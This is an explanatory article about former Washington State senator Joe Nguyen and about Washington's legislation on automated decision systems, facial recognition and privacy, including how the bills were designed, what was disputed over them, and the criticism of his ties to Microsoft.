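# Joe Nguyen and the regulation of AI in Washington State

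## Joe Nguyen's career and his views on regulating AI

Joe Nguyen (also spelled Nguyễn) is an American business executive and Democratic politician who served in the Washington State Senate from January 2019 to January 2025. His district included West Seattle, White Center and Vashon Island. As a senator, he sponsored a 2020 law on government use of facial recognition and the 2024 law that created the state's AI task force. He also sponsored or co-sponsored several other bills on data and automated decisions. Since January 2026 he has headed the Seattle Metropolitan Chamber of Commerce, a business association whose members include most of the largest companies based in the city.

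Washington's state senators have more influence on technology policy outside their state than most state senators do, partly because Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters there. Microsoft employs about 50,000 people in the state and Amazon about 87,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI State-Law Champ’s Influence Grows With Political Adaptation*, an August 2024 profile that is the fullest account of Nguyen's career. Legislators elsewhere also copy Washington's bills, including ones that Washington never passed. Keir Lamont, who tracks state privacy laws at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told Bloomberg Law that at least 17 of those laws descend from a proposal first made in Washington. Bills in South Dakota, Idaho, Maryland and California closely imitated Nguyen's own 2020 facial recognition bill, according to Quartz's *Microsoft is shaping facial recognition bills across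 the US*.

### Career

Nguyen earned degrees in finance and humanities at Seattle University and became an investment analyst at the bank UBS, which he left in 2007. He then worked for the travel company Expedia, and in 2013 he joined Microsoft, where he rose to senior program manager. He won his Senate seat in November 2018 with 58 percent of the vote. Washington legislators officially work part-time (the job paid $57,876 a year in 2024), and Nguyen stayed at Microsoft until 2022, so he was employed by a technology company while making technology law for most of his first four-year term.

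Nguyen says his reputation as the Senate's technical member began at a 2019 budget meeting about ferry lines, where he asked to use a staff member's computer and built a spreadsheet model of the options in five minutes. Steve Hobbs, who chaired the meeting, told Bloomberg Law that his memory of the details had faded, but that Nguyen stood out on technology that day and later.

In 2021 Nguyen ran for King County executive, the top elected post in Seattle's county, and lost. In 2023 he became chair of the Senate's Committee on Environment, Energy and Technology (the technology committee), succeeding Reuven Carlyle, a fellow Democrat who had retired. He was also a leading Democratic negotiator on a state budget of roughly $70 billion.

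Nguyen resigned from the Senate on January 15, 2025, and on the same day became director of the state Department of Commerce under the new governor, Bob Ferguson. The Seattle Metro Chamber's biography of him describes that job as supporting employers, strengthening key industries and improving the state's competitiveness. He left in December 2025 to join the Chamber.

### How a bill becomes law in Washington

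Washington's part-time legislature has a Senate and a House of Representatives. Regular sessions begin in January and last at most 105 days in odd-numbered years and 60 days in even-numbered ones. A bill's prime sponsor introduces it and leads on it, while co-sponsors add their names in support, which commits them to very little work. The bill goes first to a committee, whose chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. A bill still in committee at the session's deadline normally goes no further that year. If the committee approves the bill and the full chamber passes it, the other chamber repeats the process, and both must agree on the same text. Nguyen's task force bill, Senate Bill 5838, reached this last stage in 2024, when a 30 to 19 vote settled the two chambers' amendments and sent the bill to the governor, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General.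 The governor may sign a bill, veto it, or veto single sections and sign the rest. Governor Jay Inslee used this partial veto on the 2020 facial recognition law to remove a section creating a legislative task force on the technology, because the budget had no money for it, according to Inside Privacy's *Washington enacts new facial recognition law*.

Two terms recur in these bills. An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about people or helps an official make one, for example on a benefit claim or a prison sentence, though the exact definition varies by bill. A private right of action lets an injured person sue under a law. Without it, enforcement is left to officials, usually the state attorney general, and depends on that office's funding and interest. Technology companies have long opposed private rights of action, while privacy groups have sought them. The issue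 was a major reason Washington's consumer privacy bill failed in 2020, according to the law firm Orrick's *Tale of Two Acts* (2020).

### Stated views on regulating AI

In autumn 2023 Nguyen testified before Connecticut lawmakers who were working on legislation to restrict private companies' use of automated decision-making in housing, finance and other parts of the economy. According to Bloomberg Law, he told them that AI, like many technologies, is neither good nor bad, and that what matters is how people use it. He said that it might cause widespread job losses and that legislators should talk about that. But he also said that legislatures are "fundamentally set up to solve yesterday's problems" and should avoid rules that stifle innovation, citing the billions of dollars that Microsoft and Amazon invest in Washington and the well-paid jobs there. He added that enforcement would be the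 most important part of their bill, because that is where lawyers come in and things get expensive.

Most of these views are compatible with either strict or light regulation. Someone who thinks that only the use of a technology matters can still want strict rules on particular uses, which is what Connecticut was considering. Nguyen took the slowness of legislatures as a reason to hold back, but it could also be a reason to write broad rules early, before problems arise. His remark about enforcement was more telling, because the cost of lawsuits is companies' main complaint about private rights of action. Bloomberg Law took the remark as an allusion to the dispute that had left Washington without a comprehensive privacy law.

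James Maroney, the Connecticut state senator involved, told Bloomberg Law that Jay Summerson, a senior director of government affairs at Microsoft, had suggested Nguyen for that panel. Nguyen said he did not recall ever meeting Summerson, and Microsoft did not comment. The two accounts are compatible, since Summerson could have given Maroney the name without ever speaking to Nguyen. If Maroney's account is right, someone whose job was to represent Microsoft to governments expected Nguyen's testimony to be useful, but this does not show that Microsoft influenced what he said.

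Nguyen had used the line about yesterday's problems before, and not always to urge restraint. He has described it as some of the best advice he received when he entered the legislature. In January 2024, while promoting the task force bill, he used a version of it as a reason for the state to start studying AI. He said that the legislature "is set up to solve yesterday's problems tomorrow" and that there were probably more than 150 AI bills across the country, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Task force proposed to study impacts of artificial intelligence* (2024).

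He was more specific in a 2024 podcast interview, excerpted in GeekWire's *How this state senator uses AI to augment his staff*. He said safeguards should address outcomes, with "a certain level of review" in high-risk areas where a mistake could harm someone, such as law enforcement, surveillance, financial matters and interviews. Society should also decide which uses are off limits, he said. He singled out the danger of automated bias, meaning unfair treatment that software repeats across many cases. He added that Washington has to get its laws right because other places adopt them.

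This goes much further than the Connecticut testimony. It partly explains how rules could depend on a system's use, by making them stricter as the harm from a mistake gets worse. But Nguyen did not address the details that tend to decide whether AI bills succeed or fail: who would carry out the review, whether it would come before or after a system goes into use, and what would happen to a company or agency that skipped it.

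Nguyen's concern about harm dates from the start of his legislative career. When Inslee signed the facial recognition law in March 2020, Nguyen said that the technology was already in use "without much concern for the moral implications", and that the law would put checks and balances on it, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Governor signs facial recognition regulations into law* (2020). In the 2024 interview, he called the bill probably the most contentious he had ever done and said it had been hard to explain why the state needed a careful policy that would not ban technology by accident. He expressed concern about both harm and innovation in that interview, so these remarks don't necessarily show a shift from one to the other. His emphasis seems to depend at least partly on the audience.

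Nguyen also told GeekWire that he expected AI to widen the gap between people who can use technology and people who cannot. In response, he favored a basic income to support people while they learn new skills, not to replace wages. He wanted the state to help pay for AI research, space and equipment, as he said it had done for earlier industries. He was also enthusiastic about using ChatGPT himself. He had it supply facts and arguments for budget meetings ("We won every single time"), summarize long reports, and brief him for a three-day negotiation on forestry, a subject he said he knew nothing about. He described turning to his staff for what ChatGPT could not provide, but in the published excerpts he does not mention checking its answers. This is a little surprising, since he wanted some review of high-risk uses, though budget meetings were not among the areas he named.

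### The charge of closeness to the technology industry

Critics have said since 2020 that Nguyen is too close to the companies he helped to regulate. The Next Web's *Washington state passes Microsoft-approved facial recognition laws* (2020) pointed out that Microsoft lobbied hard for the facial recognition bill while it employed Nguyen, the bill's prime sponsor. Quartz went further and reported that a Microsoft employee wrote the law.

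Bloomberg Law also reported that Nguyen still owned up to $29,999 in Microsoft stock in 2024. Early in his career he had made a point of refusing corporate donations, but in 2023 he accepted three donations of $1,000. They came from Microsoft, from a lobbyist with links to Amazon, and from a trade group connected to both companies, the Entertainment Software Association. The cable company Charter Communications gave $1,200, the most one donor may give over a four-year Senate term. Nguyen explained that refusing such money had worked to his "detriment" because colleagues who accepted it took his refusal as a sign that he was not a team player.

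Nguyen denies that Microsoft has had undue influence over him. He told Bloomberg Law that he had been neither cozy with the technology companies nor their adversary, that all his life experience shapes how he legislates, and that he had never discussed legislative business with his employers or clients. That last claim is a strong one, because Microsoft employed him while it was lobbying for his bill. Microsoft did not comment on the claim.

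The donations look like the weakest part of the case because they are small and came three years after the facial recognition law. Bloomberg Law also found that Nguyen's positions matched Microsoft's on significant issues, both while he worked there and afterwards, and this deserves more weight. On private rights of action, he said he was not opposed to letting residents sue, but saw no point in backing the idea when the technology companies were against it. His frank account shows how an industry can shape a bill without persuading the bill's supporters, but it doesn't show that his salary or shares played a part. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, offered another explanation, which is that many of Nguyen's constituents work for these companies and like them. Kovacevich has an interest in that explanation, but what he says about the constituents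 is hard to dispute.

People who worked with Nguyen tend to describe him as pragmatic, but they differ over whether to admire this. Carlyle, who had recruited him as an ally on the consumer privacy bill, said that Nguyen began on the party's far left and came to see that legislating depends on relationships, incremental steps and compromise. Lorena González, legislative director of the ACLU of Washington, a civil liberties group, called him "a very good progressive ally" on policing, sentencing and taxes. She said he was "much more pragmatic" on technology, which was not entirely praise, since the ACLU had wanted a complete ban on government use of facial recognition.

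The Washington Policy Center, a free-market think tank, criticized the task force bill from the other direction, arguing that its sponsors wanted oversight without knowing what to oversee. It also reported Nguyen's view that AI could be the state's next big industry.

### At Commerce and the Chamber, 2025 and 2026

Most of what is known about Nguyen's views on regulating AI dates from before 2025. Since then he has spoken about AI mainly as a source of growth, and the rules he has argued over concern data centers. Those disputes are about electricity, land and taxes, so they are little evidence of whether he would still want review of software that makes decisions about people.

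When he took over at Commerce, he announced priorities centered on equity, affordability and environmental justice, according to the Washington State Department of Commerce's *Former state senator Joe Nguyễn hits the ground running at Commerce Department* (2025). By May he was calling for new transmission lines, battery storage and clean power to meet demand from cloud computing and AI. If the whole agency worked only on energy capacity, he said in *Can one agency reboot Washington state?* (2025), "that would do more for technology than anything." In October he sat on the opening panel of Seattle AI Week, an industry event, where he and other officials spoke about the opportunity AI offered the state and the need for government and industry to work together, according to Northwest Quantum Nexus' *Choosing Abundance*.

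Commerce also had a seat on a data center workgroup that Ferguson created in early 2025, led by the Department of Revenue. The group's preliminary report of December 2025 was the background to House Bill 2515, which Representative Beth Doglio and others introduced the next month to regulate data centers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington Legislature Punts Comprehensive Data Center Legislation to Next Year* (2026). Nguyen, who was at the Chamber by then, publicly opposed the bill.

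In an opinion article that February, Nguyễn and Kurtenbach (2026) accepted the bill's aims, which were to protect other electricity customers, keep the grid reliable and meet the state's clean energy goals. They argued that large users already pay the full cost of their service and that regulators can stop utilities from shifting costs onto households. They said new restrictions would push investment to other states without reducing anyone's use of online services, so the state should build clean power faster. It is plausible that restrictions in a single state would push investment elsewhere. The argument about costs depends on how well the existing rules work, and the article gives no figures on that. The legislature put the bill off until 2027.

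Nguyen made a similar argument against a proposed pause on large data centers in Seattle. He told Axios (2026) in May that the city's policies were "more symbolic than they are functional" and that the projects would go elsewhere. The city council still voted unanimously on June 9 for a one-year moratorium on applications for large new data centers, according to The Seattle Times' *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026).

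At the Chamber, Nguyen has spoken more broadly about the strain between government and business. He told GeekWire in 2026 that while at Commerce he had grown worried about a divide between legislators and companies, and that people in Seattle vilify the technology industry while expecting it to pay for everything. At the Chamber's annual meeting in September, he argued that the region cannot fund public services, housing and transit unless it protects its economy (Cook, 2026, *You cannot fund compassion from an empty treasury*).

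## Bills on automated decisions by government agencies, 2019 to 2023

In January 2019, the month he entered the Senate, Nguyen co-sponsored Senate Bill 5527, which would have required public agencies in Washington to get permission before using software to make decisions or help officials make them. LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* lists Bob Hasegawa, a Seattle Democrat, as prime sponsor and Karen Keiser as the other co-sponsor. Hasegawa brought the idea back as SB 5116, which senators considered in 2021 and 2022, and as SB 5356 in 2023. Nguyen is not listed as a sponsor of either bill, but by 2023 he chaired the technology committee, and SB 5356 did not advance beyond it.

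The 2019 bill specified the details of review that Nguyen's 2024 remarks did not, but his co-sponsorship is weak evidence that he favored those details.

### How the 2019 bill would have worked

Representative Zack Hudgins introduced a companion bill in the House two days after Hasegawa's, and LegiScan's *WA SB5527* records the two as crossfiled. The companion, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1655* (2019), sets out the procedure in detail. Suppose the state's unemployment agency wants to buy software that scores claims for likely fraud.

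The software would count as an automated decision system even if it didn't use machine learning, because the bill defined such a system as any algorithm that uses "data-based analytics to make or support government decisions, judgments, or conclusions". A spreadsheet formula that adds up warning signs would arguably count too, and the definition's breadth later caused problems.

The bill would forbid software that stopped payments by itself, because no system could make a final decision affecting a resident's legal rights without human intervention. It also banned systems that discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, and systems that trigger weapons without human intervention. An agency could apply to use software that only flagged claims for an employee to decide. The bill did not specify how carefully the employee had to check each flag, so someone who confirmed every one within seconds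 might have met the requirement.

To apply, the agency would write an algorithmic accountability report explaining what the software does, what data it uses, which decisions it supports and the evidence of its benefits. The report would also cover costs, staff training, possible harm to civil rights or marginalized communities, and how the agency would reduce that harm. The state's chief privacy officer would post the report online and take public comments for at least 30 days. A commenter might object, for example, that the software flags claimants who share an address, which would count against large families. The officer would then approve, refuse or change the report, and the agency could not use the software without approval.

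Once the software was running, the agency would have to tell claimants that it was in use, name the vendor and version, and explain how to contest a decision. A claimant who lost benefits could appeal to a human with the power to reverse the decision. The decision could also be suspended immediately, which presumably means that payments could continue during the appeal. The agency would have to explain its reasons in words a layperson could understand. The bill barred nondisclosure clauses, so the vendor could not use one to refuse to cooperate. It also required access to the software and its data for outside testing, but did not require anyone to run a test.

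The bill also extended the state's Law Against Discrimination to automated decision systems, so treating a claimant worse because of national origin would be an unfair practice even when software did it. It left open whether a higher rate of false flags for one group would be enough to prove an unfair practice. An injured person could sue the agency for a court order, including one restoring the benefit. This private right of action was narrower than the ones that technology companies fought in privacy bills, since it applied to agencies rather than companies and did not mention damages.

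LegiScan records no committee action on SB 5527 after its referral. HB 1655 got further. At its hearing on February 6, 2019, supporters described a Texas school district where no employee could explain the software's judgments of teachers, and nobody testified against the bill, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1655* (2019). About two weeks later, the House technology committee, which Hudgins chaired, replaced the bill with a version that had no bans, accountability reports, minimum standards or right to sue. The new version, the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1655* (2019), kept only an inventory of state systems, rules to address any bias the inventory revealed, and the anti-discrimination clause. Members of both parties supported it, but it died in the House Appropriations Committee, according to LegiScan's *WA HB1655*.

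### How the proposal changed by 2023

Hasegawa's next bill, SB 5116 (Washington State Legislature, *Establishing guidelines for government procurement and use of automated decision systems*, 2021), was stricter. It kept the prior approval requirement and would have banned agencies from using certain kinds of AI profiling in public places or for decisions with legal effects. Such profiling uses software to infer things like a person's character or political affiliation. Agencies would have had to bring their existing systems into compliance by January 2022 or stop using them. The bill would also have delayed the 2020 facial recognition law by five years.

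A rewrite proposed in January 2022 gave agencies more time and created a review board, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 5116* (2022). The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5356* (2023) kept both changes. It differed from the 2019 bill in these ways:

| | HB 1655 (2019) | SB 5356 (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems covered | Any algorithm that uses data to make or support government decisions | Only those that lead government to treat residents or businesses differently, or that produce statistically significant disparities |
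| Final decisions without a human | Banned where legal rights are at stake | No ban, but agencies must disclose them |
| New systems | Chief privacy officer approves, changes or refuses the report | Until 2026, the agency files a report a month ahead; after that, an 11-member board makes a finding |
| Existing systems | No separate timetable | Reports due by January 2026, in order of priority; otherwise the agency stops using the system or gets an extension |
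| Testing for bias | Vendor must allow it | Independent evaluation for high-risk systems |
| Appeals | "Timely" | Within 20 days |
| Lawsuits | Court orders against the agency | Court orders, plus legal fees for people who win |

SB 5356 was milder in most respects, and it is unclear whether the board could have stopped an agency from using a bad system. From 2026, an agency would have needed a finding from the board before using a new system, but one of the two possible findings was that the agency had failed to show that the system met the standards. The board would have published that finding and sent it to the legislature and the governor, and the agency could have revised its report and tried again. The section on findings does not plainly forbid an agency to use a system after such a finding, but another section mentions "denials", so the drafters may have intended to forbid it.

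SB 5356 was stronger on testing, though. The fraud software in the example would probably rank as high-risk, because a false flag can cut off someone's income, and the agency would then need an independent evaluation of the software's accuracy and bias. If an agency had only the vendor's word that someone had examined an existing system for bias, it had to attribute the claim to the vendor rather than report it as fact. Other parts of the bill were carelessly drafted. For example, the state's guidance for agencies was due on January 1, 2023, twelve days before the bill's first reading.

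### The 2021 workgroup

The legislature did not pass SB 5116 in 2021, but it provided $12,000 for a workgroup on automated decision systems. Katy Ruckle, the state's chief privacy officer, chaired it with David Luxton, a psychologist who had worked at the Department of Corrections. Its members came from state agencies and from research and advocacy groups, including the ACLU of Washington. The workgroup's findings, published in the Office of the Chief Information Officer's *Automated Decision-Making Systems Workgroup Report* (2021), are the best evidence of how a Washington agency used one of these systems.

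The group studied WA ONE, which the Department of Corrections uses to predict whether people in prison or under supervision will reoffend. About 27,000 adults have a WA ONE classification at any time, and it affects which programs they enter and how often officers contact them. The vendor treated the algorithm as proprietary, so the public could not examine it, and even the department had only a limited understanding of how it worked. WA ONE scored 0.72 for accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that, given a randomly chosen person who reoffended and another who did not, the tool will have scored the person who reoffended higher about 72 percent of the time.

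The workgroup found no adequate testing of WA ONE for bias, and the limited review that existed pointed to possible disparities. This doesn't prove that the tool is biased, but it means the department was classifying thousands of people with a tool that nobody had properly checked, which the bills were meant to prevent.

The members agreed on seven recommendations. They said the state should rank its systems to decide which to examine first, assess new systems during purchase, assess the existing systems with the most serious effects, and be open about the systems' use and testing. They also said it should adopt a framework for deciding which uses to prohibit, monitor systems for unequal effects, and train employees about automation bias, the tendency to trust software over contrary evidence.

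After many hours of discussion, they still disagreed about how to define an automated decision system. Some wanted to include everything that uses an algorithm, even Excel spreadsheets with built-in formulas, and to rely on the ranking to keep trivial systems from taking up staff time. Others feared that such a broad definition would include too many unimportant systems.

Supporters of the later bills often cited the workgroup's consensus, but it covered less than the bills did. The workgroup's seven recommendations did not include a review board, a deadline for abandoning unreviewed systems or a right to sue. A member could therefore endorse the report and oppose the bill, as Ruckle did in 2022, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *Another try at regulating Automated Decision Systems in Washington state* (2023). Jon Pincus, who wrote the article, was a workgroup member and testified for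 the bills.

### Cost, breadth and a veto

Ruckle testified in January 2022 before the Senate's budget committee, Ways & Means. Sherri Sheridan of Governor Inslee's office also opposed SB 5116 there, warning that it could endanger systems the state depends on. The committee scheduled a vote for February 7 but took no action, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*.

Cost was one obstacle. Pincus reported that official estimates put the cost of the first two years at $8.5 million for the 2021 bill and $23 million for SB 5356. Both estimates were partial, so the full cost could have been higher. The increase is odd because the bill had become milder, though the independent evaluations would have cost money. The $23 million is about 0.03 percent of a two-year state budget of roughly $70 billion. Pincus argued that delay would make the work more expensive and expose the state to more lawsuits.

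The Association of Washington Cities' *Senate looks to create new requirements for automated decision systems* (2022) objected to SB 5116's unfunded reporting requirements, extra staff time, new legal liability and rules imposed by a state agency without local input. It also told the association's members that the bill would prohibit any automated decision system "that may impact an individual", which considerably overstated the ban. SB 5356 later covered only state bodies, which addressed most of the cities' objections.

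The dispute over the bill's breadth was harder to settle. At a hearing in January 2021, the state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs and the Internet Association, a technology industry group, asked whether the bill would cover routine tools such as red light cameras and DNA analysis. The sheriffs' association also mentioned software that uses crime reports to direct patrols. Jennifer Lee of the ACLU of Washington told GeekWire that this kind of software can repeat existing racial bias because it depends on where police have patrolled in the past. A clearer definition would have helped with red light cameras, but not with patrol software, which one side offered as an example of legitimate use and the other particularly wanted to examine.

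After no bill passed, legislators added a provision to the 2022 supplemental budget that would have directed the state's chief information officer to write requirements for automated decision systems by June 30, and every agency to list its systems by January 2023. Nguyen was one of three senators who introduced the budget bill, at the request of the state's budget office, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 5693* (2022), but this does not show that he was involved in the provision. Inslee vetoed the provision on April 1. In the veto message, the Washington Governor's office (2022) called the timeline infeasible, given "pressing technology threats" that the chief information officer had to address. Inslee instead directed the state technology agency (WaTech) to produce guidance and a preliminary inventory by November 30, 2023.

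### The hearing of February 15, 2023

The governor's office therefore already opposed SB 5356 when it reached Nguyen's committee. The bill's sponsors included the committee's vice chair, Liz Lovelett, and a Republican, Jeff Wilson. Nguyen scheduled a hearing for February 15, two days before the deadline for committees to act on policy bills.

Pincus counted 790 people and organizations who registered support and 19 who registered opposition. The opponents included the governor's office, WaTech and two technology industry groups, TechNet and the Washington Technology Industry Association. Signing in takes little effort, so the numbers measure how well supporters organized better than they measure public opinion. None of the opponents testified. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 5356* (2023) lists eight speakers in favor and one, from the sheriffs' association, who took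 no side and asked for a clearer definition.

Anne Paxton of the Unemployment Law Project testified that Michigan's automated system had falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and that Washington used the same vendor. She said more than 100,000 people in Washington had received notices demanding repayment after they did not answer questionnaires the system sent. This is a good argument for notice and appeal, but it doesn't establish how many of Washington's demands were wrong. Cyndi Hoenhous, who spoke for a group of patients with chronic pain, said that 17 percent of the high scores from NarxCare, software that scores patients for signs of drug misuse, were false.

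Hasegawa told the committee that he had drafted a substitute that was "only a shell of the original bill". It moved almost everything into a statement of intent with no legal force. The governor's office did not respond to the substitute, so he did not offer it as an amendment. He asked the committee to advance the bill anyway so that talks could continue.

The committee did not act before the deadline. As chair, Nguyen had more say over this than any other member. Pincus, who had predicted that Nguyen and the committee might "kick the can down the road", does not report any explanation from Nguyen. The known facts are consistent with Nguyen opposing the bill, not wanting to spend time on one that Inslee might veto, lacking the votes, or wanting to see the inventory first.

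### Rules for state agencies now

Automated decision systems were hard to count. WaTech found 31 automated decision systems among 6,125 applications in 2022 and 129 among 8,379 in 2023, according to its *Automated Decision Systems Inventory* (2023). Most of the increase probably came from a change in the questions. In 2022 agencies judged for themselves whether an application was an automated decision system, and WaTech's *Automating Decision-Making System (ADS) Definition Guidance* (2022) excluded systems that apply criteria set by law. In 2023 WaTech asked whether an application used personal information and whether it made decisions that affect people, and counted every application for which both answers were yes. Some agencies did not answer in either year.

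The 2022 list includes the lottery's jackpot system and an email security product but nothing from the Department of Corrections. WA ONE does not appear by name in the 2022 or 2023 list, although the 2023 list includes the department's general offender database, which may contain it. WaTech recommended a closer review.

WaTech's *Automated Decision Systems Procurement and Use Guidance* (2023) recommends ten activities, including periodic testing, audit trails and a way for affected people to have decisions reviewed. These match the first ten of the workgroup's eleven guiding principles. The guidance omits the eleventh, reviewing systems already in use, perhaps because it is mainly about buying new ones. WaTech also tells agencies to "exercise discretion and flexibility".

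WaTech adopted the state's AI policy, *DATA-04 AI Policy*, on December 11, 2025. It requires agencies to identify in their annual inventories which applications use AI. Before putting a new AI system into use, agencies must identify the intended results and make sure the technology suits them. They must also maintain processes to assess and control the system's risks. A separate law covers facial recognition. WaTech's *Washington's AI Strategy and Roadmap* builds on the policy with a plan to move promising AI projects into everyday use under common standards, including human oversight.

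For the unemployment agency, these duties would mean listing its fraud software, deciding what it is for and managing the risks. The agency would make those decisions itself, whereas the 2019 bill left the decision to the chief privacy officer after a month of public comment. The policy is also narrower in that it applies only to AI. If the agency flagged claims with a simple formula, it might have only the discretionary guidance to follow, even though the workgroup had warned that simple systems can do serious harm when they affect many people.

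## The facial recognition law of 2020 and the consumer privacy bills

Nguyen had more success with a narrower subject, facial recognition. He was the prime sponsor of Senate Bill 6280, which governs how state and local agencies in Washington may use the technology. Governor Inslee signed it on March 31, 2020, and it took effect on July 1, 2021. It was the first state law of its kind, according to MRSC's *New Regulations for the Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, a guide for local governments. Like Hasegawa's 2019 bill, it requires agencies to publish a report on the software before they use it, but no official has to approve the report.

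Nguyen was also the second-named sponsor of two versions of the Washington Privacy Act, a bill on companies' use of personal data. It never passed, though other states copied it. The House and Senate disagreed over both measures, and one of the main disputes each time was whether people could sue.

### What a police department has to do

A city police department that wants software to compare a face in a shop's security video with its booking photos first files a notice of intent with the city council, stating its purpose, and then writes an accountability report. Washington State's *Facial Recognition* (2023), a set of slides from the state privacy office, lists what goes into the report. The department must name the vendor and version, describe the data and the decisions the software will support, and set rules on who may use the software and how long the data will be kept. It must also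 describe the likely effects on civil liberties and marginalized communities, and require the vendor to disclose any complaints of bias.

The report must give the software's rate of false matches and explain how the department will deal with any independently measured error rate above 1 percent. Software that wrongly matches 0.1 percent of the pairs of faces it compares, a tenth of that threshold, will still produce about 100 false matches in a search of 100,000 booking photos.

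The department must take public comments on a draft report, hold at least three community meetings and "consider the issues raised by the public". It then sends the final report to the council and publishes it at least 90 days before using the software. The council posts the report but does not vote on it. The department must update the report every two years and consult the public again before using the software for a new purpose.

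Before relying on the software for decisions with serious effects, the department must test it under real conditions, which here would mean on grainy shop footage. The vendor must also give outsiders a technical way to test whether the software works equally well across groups defined by race, skin tone, gender, age or disability. If a test finds a material unfair difference, the vendor has 90 days to draw up and carry out a plan to reduce it. But the law does not require anyone to run such an outside test, or require the department to stop using the software while the vendor reduces the difference.

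The law requires periodic training for staff who operate the software, covering its limits and how to interpret its results. It also requires meaningful human review of decisions with serious effects, including those in criminal justice, but the reviewer needs only this training and the authority to change the decision. Jennifer Lee of the ACLU of Washington argued that reviewers routinely defer to computers. Maria De-Arteaga, who studies human reviewers at the University of Texas at Austin, told Quartz that their success at catching mistakes depends on their training and on how much time they have, but the law does not address how much time they get.

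Some rules apply specifically to police. Officers may not use a match as the only basis for probable cause, search with a sketch, or alter an image in ways the vendor did not intend. A department must tell defendants in good time before trial that it used the software on them. No agency may use facial recognition on people because of their race, religion or politics, or use it to record how they exercise their right to free speech.

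The detective in the example would not need a warrant, because a single search with an old image is not among the uses that require it. According to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020), an agency needs a warrant for ongoing surveillance, real-time or near real-time identification, and persistent tracking. Ongoing surveillance means following a particular person through public places over time. Persistent tracking means following someone whom the agency has not identified, for example by keeping their facial data for more than 48 hours. Even for these uses, an agency does not need a warrant in an emergency, and an ordinary court order is enough to look for a missing person or identify a dead one.

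Legislators' announcements made this rule sound broader than it was. Washington Senate Democrats said at the signing that the law limited the technology to gathering evidence of serious crimes under a warrant. That description was closer to the bill the Senate had passed in February.

The law also fully exempts several uses, including the Department of Licensing's system for catching people who apply for a second license under another name, uses that federal rules require, and identity checks on travelers at airports and seaports.

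Press accounts differ on who enforces the law. Bloomberg Law reported that only the state attorney general does, but the law's text doesn't give the attorney general that role or set any penalties. A defendant could presumably still challenge facial recognition evidence in court, and a council could refuse to pay for the software. The law provides for almost no enforcement, though Nguyen later stressed enforcement to Connecticut legislators.

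### The fight in the legislature

At the bill's first hearing, on January 15, 2020, the only witnesses in favor were Nguyen and Ryan Harkins of Microsoft, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 6280* (2020). Some opponents thought the bill was too weak, and others thought it was too strict.

The state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs argued that nobody expects privacy in public, so police should not need a warrant to scan faces there. Motorola, which sells facial recognition systems, also called the warrant rule too onerous. The police argument is reasonable for an officer who happens to recognize someone on the street, but much weaker for software that could follow thousands of people across a city's cameras, something no police force has enough officers to do.

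Lee told the committee that the bill ignored the interests of marginalized communities. Nguyen replied that he had met plenty of community representatives. Lee answered that respecting those communities would mean pausing use of the technology until the public could say whether it wanted it at all, according to MacSurfer's *Microsoft Looms Over the Privacy Debate in Its Home State*, a copy of a January 2020 WIRED article. They were partly addressing different questions, since consulting people about how to regulate a technology does not settle whether to allow it. Nguyen wanted to prevent harmful uses, such as tracking protesters, while keeping beneficial ones, such as finding a kidnapper, but a pause would have stopped both.

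The Senate passed the bill by 30 votes to 18 on February 19. In the House, opponents compared facial recognition to plutonium, which has a few good uses and is otherwise extremely dangerous. They also complained that the bill had no consequences for an agency that failed to report. Representative Debra Entenman had proposed a three-year moratorium. The House instead passed a much stricter version of Nguyen's bill on March 6, by 63 votes to 33. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020) describes that version, which differed from the final law in these ways:

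| | House version | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| City council | Approves the notice and adopts the report | Receives the notice and posts the report |
| Software already in use | Agency suspends it until it complies | No notice or report until the contract comes up for renewal |
| Warrant | For any surveillance | For ongoing surveillance, real-time identification and persistent tracking |
| Annual report | From every agency using the technology | Only from agencies that applied for a warrant |
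| Lawsuits against agencies | Court orders and legal fees | No provision |
| Private companies | Notice and consent rules, with damages of at least $7,500 per violation | Not covered |

Cities objected to the right to sue. In *House passes amended facial recognition bill with private right of action added* (2020), the Association of Washington Cities urged members to contact their legislators immediately to have that right removed. The right was modest, because a winning plaintiff would have received a court order and legal fees but no damages from the city.

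The Senate refused the House's changes, so the two chambers appointed negotiators. Their first compromise, the Washington State Legislature's *ESSB 6280* (2020), dropped the right to sue and the council's power of approval. But it kept rules for private companies and would have required a warrant for any identification, including the detective's search of booking photos. The Senate did not adopt it. That same day, March 12, the last of the session, the negotiators produced a version without that warrant requirement or the rules for private companies. The House passed it 53 to 43 and the Senate 27 to 21, narrower margins than either chamber had given its own version.

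In Washington State House Democrats' *House and Senate reach agreement on facial recognition rules*, Entenman called the result "a sensible compromise". Zack Hudgins, who chaired the House technology committee, said it wasn't perfect and looked forward to working with the planned facial recognition task force on improvements. Under the House's version, eight of the task force's 21 members would have represented communities historically affected by surveillance. Inslee then vetoed the task force, which was supposed to fix the law's weaknesses. In ACLU of Washington's *ACLU-WA Statement on Insufficient Facial Recognition Regulations (SB 6280) Becoming Law*, Lee said the ACLU was "extremely disappointed", particularly about the veto, and would keep pushing for a moratorium.

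The next year, section 10 of Hasegawa's SB 5116 would have delayed the law until July 2026. Since the law restricts agencies, a delay alone would have left them with fewer restrictions for five more years. The delay would have helped the law's critics only if SB 5116's own approval process and ban on some kinds of profiling had taken effect instead. The bill failed, and the law took effect on schedule.

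### Microsoft's part in the law

Input's *A Microsoft employee penned Washington’s sketchy facial recognition law* made the same charge as Quartz, and both were referring to Nguyen. Input also complained that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised the law in a blog post that mentioned Nguyen's job only near the end. These reports establish a conflict of interest, but not that Microsoft drafted the text or that Nguyen acted on its behalf.

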